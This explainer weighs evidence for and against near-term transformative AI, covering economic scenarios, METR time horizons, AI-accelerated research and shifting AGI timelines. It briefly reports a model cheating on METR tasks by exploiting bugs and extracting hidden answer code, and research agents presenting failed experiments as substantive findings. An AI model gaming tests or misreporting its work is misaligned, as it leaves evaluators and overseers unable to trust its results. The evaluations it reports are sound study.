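# Whether governments and AI labs should treat AI as a game-changing technology of the near future

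## What does it mean to treat AI as a game-changing technology of the near future?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. Some experts expect AI to change economies, governments and the balance of power within about five years, on the scale of the industrial revolution. Others expect a powerful technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did. Governments and AI companies cannot wait for this disagreement to be settled, because budgets, laws and data centres take years to put in place, and planning them means guessing what the early 2030s will be like.

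*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which about 50 staff and outside experts worked through two futures. In both, the same AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. The futures differed only in diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into everyday use, including the changes organisations make to use it productively. With slow diffusion, the strain on public finances builds gradually. With fast diffusion, job losses come early, so income tax receipts fall just as more people need support. If a finance ministry that relies heavily on wage taxes bases its five-year budget on slow diffusion and diffusion turns out to be fast, its benefits system will still be tied to jobs that no longer exist.

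A rule written early can soon go out of date. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill for the most capable AI models, would have written into law a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (Hyperdimensional, 2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that such thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. But a regulator that waits for certainty may have no rule in place when the first serious harm occurs.

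For a lab, a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the choice is how fast to build the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading labs, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which followed in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. If Amodei is wrong about how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is, a lab that slows down loses customers to its rivals and gains little safety.

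### Three claims that people run together

Treating AI as a near-term game changer usually means accepting three claims at once:

- AI capabilities will advance fast.
- The effects on society will be fast and deep.
- Institutions should act on that expectation now.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that debates about AI and the economy often fold questions about capabilities, effects and policy into a single answer. Their survey shows that expectations about capabilities can be a poor guide to expectations about effects. They asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a proven record and the public to consider slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress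 at 61.4%. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts. Experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

A person can expect fast progress in AI and still doubt that society will change at the same speed. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They say standard growth theory permits it only if several conditions hold together, including that automation quickly reaches the whole economy and that customers will buy the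 extra output. They treat growth of 4–5% as a reasonable baseline and consider even that massive. They have also bet money on a weaker claim, that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Ball expects fast progress and deep change from AI, but he objects to burdensome policy based on that expectation. He guesses that transformative systems will first appear between 2029 and 2035, and he describes a future in which they strain nearly every institution. Laws tend to lock in their drafters' assumptions, so he wants more confidence in a prediction before he recommends a rule that imposes real burdens. He opposed SB 1047 on those grounds, and said publicly that models able to reflect on their own reasoning and catch their mistakes would change his mind. When OpenAI released o1, he concluded that it was such a model, and he later supported SB 53, California's successor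 bill. Until the evidence improves, he favours measures that make sense whenever transformative AI arrives. A reader commenting on the essay objects that inaction also locks in a path, and that good policies may become harder to pass while everyone waits. Ball's forecast that the politics of AI will become coarser gives this objection some force.

### AGI, superintelligence and general-purpose technology

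Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. Karger and colleagues set the bar at AI that outperforms the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes definitions based on measurable task performance from those based on economic transformation, and cites a large expert survey to show how much the choice of definition affects forecasts. The median expert expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 but "full automation of labor" only by 2116, a date that depends on deployment as well as ability. The experts made these forecasts before the AI of late 2026 existed, but the gap of almost 70 years is still a good reason to ask what someone means by AGI before comparing dates.

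Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump argued in a speech at the United Nations in September 2026 for calling frontier AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. A speaker who follows that usage may mean only today's best models.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) describes AI as in one sense just the latest of these technologies. But he thinks it might differ from earlier ones because it could automate intelligence itself. Earlier machines took over physical tasks or a few narrow mental ones, which made human intelligence more valuable.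 Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 2026 to work at Anthropic.

These technologies affect the economy through diffusion. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, even if it does amazing things.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

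AI systems perform best where a computer can check the answer, especially in programming and mathematics. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence of the explosion in capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person. On its original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and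 its staff found none of the designs useful. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes how expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced.

### A scale for "game-changing"

Writers on AI use "transformative" for anything from the reorganisation of one industry to a change on the scale of the agricultural revolution. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the think tank CFG, which advises European policymakers, collects these definitions and settles on "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Wealth is the easiest of these to measure, usually by growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

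Doubling times make the differences between annual growth rates easier to see. An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Moll and Imas list predictions from people close to the AI industry. Amodei predicts growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicts that the economy will double, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year.

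| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.4 | Median forecast in every group surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.7 | Economists in that survey, if AI progress is rapid |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 | Low end of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | Aschenbrenner |

Moll and Imas advise starting with how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working back to a growth rate. Being twice as rich by then requires growth of 4.7% a year, while being ten times as rich requires 16.6%, a rate that would make people a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Some totals that sound large also imply only small increases in annual growth. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, a figure that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026)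 uses for one of its scenarios. That is less than 0.7 of a percentage point a year.

Growth also has to last for AI to count as game-changing. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) notes that broadband raised US growth by about a percentage point, to around 5%, in the late 1990s. An economy growing at that rate would double in 14 years, but the boom ended long before then.

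The lower end of the scale can miss important technologies. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones stresses how steady that growth has been. Those years include the arrival of electricity, the semiconductor and the internet. A technology can evidently transform daily life without changing the growth rate much, perhaps because it replaces an older source of growth that is running out. A forecast of 2.5% growth is therefore evidence against AI having an effect like the industrial revolution's, but AI could still matter as much as electrification did.

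Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares three scenarios for the US in 2030 with the effects of past technologies. In the modest scenario, with growth of 2.4%, AI matters about as much as the internet did. At 5.4%, its impact exceeds that of the internet or the railroad. The extreme scenario, at 15.4%, has no precedent. Anthropic says the economy would then double every 4.5 years, which is right if growth compounds continuously (the formula above gives nearly five). Korinek, Jones and colleagues, who built the underlying model, attach no probabilities to the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects visible so far are equally consistent with the modest scenario and the early years of the extreme one.

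### What GDP leaves out

GDP does not measure how income is divided. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' share falls from 60% to 45%, so total labour income barely changes.

Changes in power are even harder to detect in economic data. GDP counts a weapon at its price, whether or not it changes who would win a war, and a surveillance system that lets a government crush its opponents may cost less than a motorway. One of the definitions CFG lists covers AI that irreversibly alters power structures or security worldwide, for instance through autonomous weapons or ubiquitous surveillance. A state could have good reason to treat AI as a game changer on these grounds even if its finance ministry forecast ordinary growth.

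GDP also does not reflect the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, that he expects growth of about 5% a year right up to that moment. Growth figures could not refute his view, even if it is wrong. Korinek and colleagues state that their model leaves out catastrophic risk and political economy, so even their extreme scenario covers only part of what "game-changing" could mean.

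### What governments say, and what they spend, forbid and prepare for

At the United Nations, Trump said that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". Seven months earlier, the Congressional Budget Office, whose forecasts the US Congress uses for its budgets, was projecting that AI would raise total productivity by 1% over the next decade (Fortune, 2026), or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Trump was talking about rivalry between states, while the budget office, which answers to Congress rather than to the president, was forecasting output. But the speech is a very poor guide to American fiscal plans.

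What a government funds, bans and prepares in case change comes quickly is a more reliable sign of what it expects from AI than what it says. Preparation is the easiest of these to overlook. The IMF exercise suggests that a finance ministry's preparation would include benefits that do not depend on having had a job and a system that can tax profits when wages shrink. A government could take or skip these steps whether it describes AI as an ordinary technology or the start of a new age.

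Barhoumi and colleagues note that if investors come to expect explosive growth, real interest rates can rise before any of the growth arrives, and heavily indebted governments would pay more to borrow in the meantime. When they wrote, in April 2026, interest rates gave little sign that markets expected such growth.

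## Why do some experts expect AI to transform society within a few years?

Unlike the financial markets of spring 2026, some of the people who follow AI research most closely expect explosive change by about 2030. They reason roughly as follows:

1. AI can do longer and harder tasks every few months, and a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper.
2. AI therefore does a growing share of the work of AI research.
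3. Research speeds up, which produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research again.
4. Within a few years this loop produces AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people.
5. AI of that kind changes the economy, government and the balance of power.

Researchers call the loop in this argument recursive self-improvement. There is strong evidence that AI can handle longer tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can take over open-ended research, where nobody can quickly check the answer. Experts disagree about how much that matters.

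### Longer tasks, cheaper models

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a software or research task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by METR's November 2026 update, the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached about one working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about ten working weeks in late 2027.

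A model with a one-week horizon still fails half of the week-long tasks, and the measurement has become fragile. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. METR caught the model exploiting bugs or breaking the rules more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

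Other measures have risen too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and a record 170 for mathematics alone. Moll and Imas cite another advance from 2026, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Current training methods favour subjects like mathematics and coding. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

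The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen at the same time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the amount needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 per year, not counting any improvement in chips.

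### How much AI speeds up AI research

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, four years after it could barely produce a coherent line. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model omits this episode. They also list experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at narrow research tasks, such as optimising small language models.

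Faster coding speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else changes, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research.

To measure that speed directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main results. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have climbed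 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

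This is the most important evidence for the short-timeline view, and outsiders can check very little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published figure also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later jump, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

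If the figure of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms in turn require experiments as well as ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she estimates that AI speeds up researchers about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a similar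 figure, about twelve, but people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as the threshold at which AI plausibly doubles the pace of capability gains, and it told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees with the company that their catastrophic risk was low.

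### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists describe the loop with an equation for the growth rate of technology. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate g is

g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work: with λ = 0.6, doubling the research effort raises the growth rate by only 52%. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances.

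With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant and each advance slows the next. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year.

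| Who does the research | λ | β | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | any | 0.5 | −29% | 75 years |
| AI | 0.4 | 0.5 | −7% | 14 years |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | +7% | 7.5 years |

In the bottom row the equation reaches infinity after about 15 years, which really means that it stops describing anything real some time before that. For the first few years, though, the two AI cases look similar. Both are far faster than the case with a fixed human workforce, so handing research to AI could matter enormously even if λ is below β and no explosion follows. (The 75 years are not a forecast of progress without AI, because labs have kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.)

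### What the 2026 estimates say

Data cannot pin down λ and β separately, because the level of technology has no natural unit. What researchers can estimate is a ratio. In the simple equation it is λ/β, and progress accelerates when the ratio exceeds 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that there are really two ratios, and that both must exceed 1:

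- Efficiency returns concern how much research AI produces per unit of computing power, on tasks it can already do.
- Capability returns concern the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else, while a lab that improves only capability has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli objects to simpler models because in them enough copies of a weak researcher can substitute for a brilliant one, which he finds implausible in AI research.

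He estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In 49% of his simulations, progress accelerates without limit even though the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. His central estimate for efficiency implies a fairly gentle acceleration, in which each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by about 5%. With efficiency returns of 2.52, the top of the interval, the growth rate would nearly triple with each doubling, provided that capability kept up. Most of the uncertainty that he can trace comes from the speed at which efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

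Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration in AI progress sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised productivity by about 41%, short of the 75% required. In their paper, published seven weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic, they conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising and could pass the threshold soon.

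METR's finding does not settle whether the threshold has been passed. If AI takes over a large part of the research once, progress speeds up, but it may still slow down afterwards as ideas get harder to find. A rate of progress that kept rising without faster growth in chips or staff would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than a single doubling.

### Scarce computing power

The equation above leaves out experiments. A lab with a thousand times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, if AI supplies the labour and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, research effort rises only with the square root of A. In the favourable case in the table, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A then lowers the growth rate by 13% instead of raising it, and ten doublings take 20 years instead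 of 7.5. If ideas cannot replace experiments at all, research effort eventually stops rising and progress slows as it would with a fixed number of people.

Tadepalli's model covers the chips needed to run AI systems that do research, but not shortages of chips for experiments and for training new models, so on that count his 49% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues list the same shortages, along with shortages of human labour and high-quality data, and note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing power.

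But labs keep buying more chips, and if AI raises economic output, the extra income can pay for still more. Limits on electricity and capital may eventually slow that growth, but METR, which had access to internal data that the modellers lacked, saw no such limit about to take effect at Anthropic. A shortage of computing power therefore seems a better reason to doubt an explosion lasting many doublings than to doubt another year or two of fast progress.

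### The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

The most detailed account of where the loop might lead is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario of AI development from 2025 onwards with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the industrial revolution had.

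The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many readers took it as the date they expected. Their median forecasts (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared.

The forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, *Q1 2026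 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because METR's time horizon was growing faster than the group had assumed and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. The August update shortened timelines slightly more.

METR's report on Anthropic produced the biggest jump. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They infer from METR's figures that AI now progresses 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which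 puts this development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. Since it now seems to have happened, either their model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. They looked for the fault in their model and reached no strong conclusion, and outsiders cannot rule out an overestimate while most of the evidence is secret. Lifland and colleagues' other methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods extrapolate from figures that Anthropic or its staff report about themselves.

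### Who else shortened their timelines in 2026

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to the METR report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take control from humans within six to twelve months, and he wants labs to pause until alignment and security are much better. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he asks why they needed METR to confirm what the labs had been saying for months.

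That criticism is fair. Most of the revisions respond to the same report, so they amount to roughly one new piece of evidence, however many people revise. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) provides more independent evidence because it was written before METR published. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exception was company leaders. What they said would happen in six months generally happened in six to 18 months. This supports taking short forecasts seriously, although an 18-month record cannot show whether anyone can forecast the arrival of superintelligence.

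### Amodei's argument about legislatures

Amodei sees the speed of AI progress as above all a problem for law-making. Congress can take several years to act. In that time, he argues, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI that would reshape policy as thoroughly as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. He thinks AI will likely reach that level if existing trends continue for another year or two.

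He describes Anthropic's own position more cautiously than that might suggest. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 for much the same reason. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would support better-targeted rules later.

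Amodei believes that evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose computer security abilities showed that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow, and perhaps risks from AI systems that act on their own. He wants the United States to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and audits and the power to block or reverse a release. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a policy framework for workers who lose their jobs.

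The case for testing is stronger than the forecast that accompanies it. If models can already help to attack a power grid, a legislature has reason to require tests whether or not a country of geniuses arrives by 2028. The forecast rests on "scaling laws", which Amodei describes as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities. But the original scaling laws relate computing power to how accurately a model predicts text. Better prediction has so far led to broader ability, but the laws do not guarantee that this will continue. Amodei also runs a company whose value depends on investors believing in rapid progress. He may still be right, and the rules he is asking for would bind his own company.

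### Does progress carry over to open-ended research?

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, and the record scores in mathematics come from problems with definite solutions. Much research is different because a researcher has to choose a promising question, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach has failed.

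A project called CRUX tested whether AI agents can do this. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. They also had full access to the web, but could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

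Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature well enough to impress the reviewers, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' initial ones. But they lacked judgement. They dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as substantive findings. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, they responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

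Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which might have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues concede all this and have released the reviews and other materials so that others can judge. Bias seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents' own reviews identified many of the same faults.

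A more serious reply is that the models tested are out of date. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and found nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. Evidence from November suggests that the gap has not closed. Newsroom America reports that in METR's update, which included tasks that call for judgement, models failed to design useful tests of AI and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

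These results are hard to reconcile with the shortest forecasts. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to fit METR's estimate, the typical run assumed that by September 2026 AI already had the "research taste" of a median researcher, the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing. The CRUX agents, a few months earlier, showed no such ability. Perhaps unreleased AI systems are much better at this, or perhaps the forecasting model attributes the speed-up to the wrong cause.

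However, labs may not need agents with good taste to go faster. People can choose the questions while AI does the engineering, and that division of labour could account for much of the acceleration METR found. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a well-defined score. They also suggest a possible way to train judgement. The agents' internal reviewer rejected every draft, and if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, labs could use their verdicts as training rewards. But both papers were bad, so the trial cannot show whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

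The CRUX trial is therefore better evidence against the full automation of AI research in the immediate future than against fast progress with people still in charge. In the equation, research effort rises in proportion to A only if AI can do nearly all of the research. As long as people must supply the judgement, the number of people limits how much AI can speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously. They plan to repeat the trial regularly with newer models and want such tests to give early warning of it.

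Even a fully automated AI laboratory might not produce AI that can do most other cognitive work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones used in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could improve very fast while the broad ones lagged, for instance because AI research has clear scores to optimise and the work of a hospital or ministry does not. Broad abilities would also take time to spread, because organisations adopt new tools slowly.

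## Why do others expect the transformation to take decades?

Other experts expect AI to transform society over decades, mainly because they expect adoption to be slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will arrive only as fast as people, companies and laws change. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, whether the word suits a view that allows for such large changes. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

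In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explained that its forecast of slow effects holds even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against the forecast. It could still be right about the economy even if everything METR has measured is correct.

This also makes the view hard to test. Its proponents describe its core as almost a tautology: AI affects society only when people deploy it, and many steps lie between a better model and a changed workplace. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for later years. They have some reason to distrust such scenarios. In 2021 one of those forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were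 remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were not.

### From a new model to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed society into stages. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building the next large language model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into two stages, in which individuals first adopt a tool and organisations, laws and norms then adapt to it. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, give each stage its own measure and speed limits.

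| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much users gain | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tool, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

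A capable model still has to be made into a useful product. AI can pass the bar exam, but most of a lawyer's work is unlike answering exam questions. Products also have to be reliable. If an AI agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and cannot catch its own mistakes, it completes a 20-step job without an error only 36% of the time.

Products improve through use, so innovation often has to wait for adoption. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. A self-driving car needs time on the road to become safe, but regulators and passengers accept it only where it is already fairly safe. Jones (2026) uses the same example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, noting that more than 20 years have passed since the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

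Changes that need many people to act together are the least predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of not modernising it are obvious.

### Electric factories and a sepsis alarm

Electricity is the standard example of a slow reorganisation. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in the US economy until 1920, and its largest effects on productivity took 40 years to appear. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through a central shaft and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order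 of the work, which required new buildings, new jobs and years of trial and error. If AI is similar, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else will gain little.

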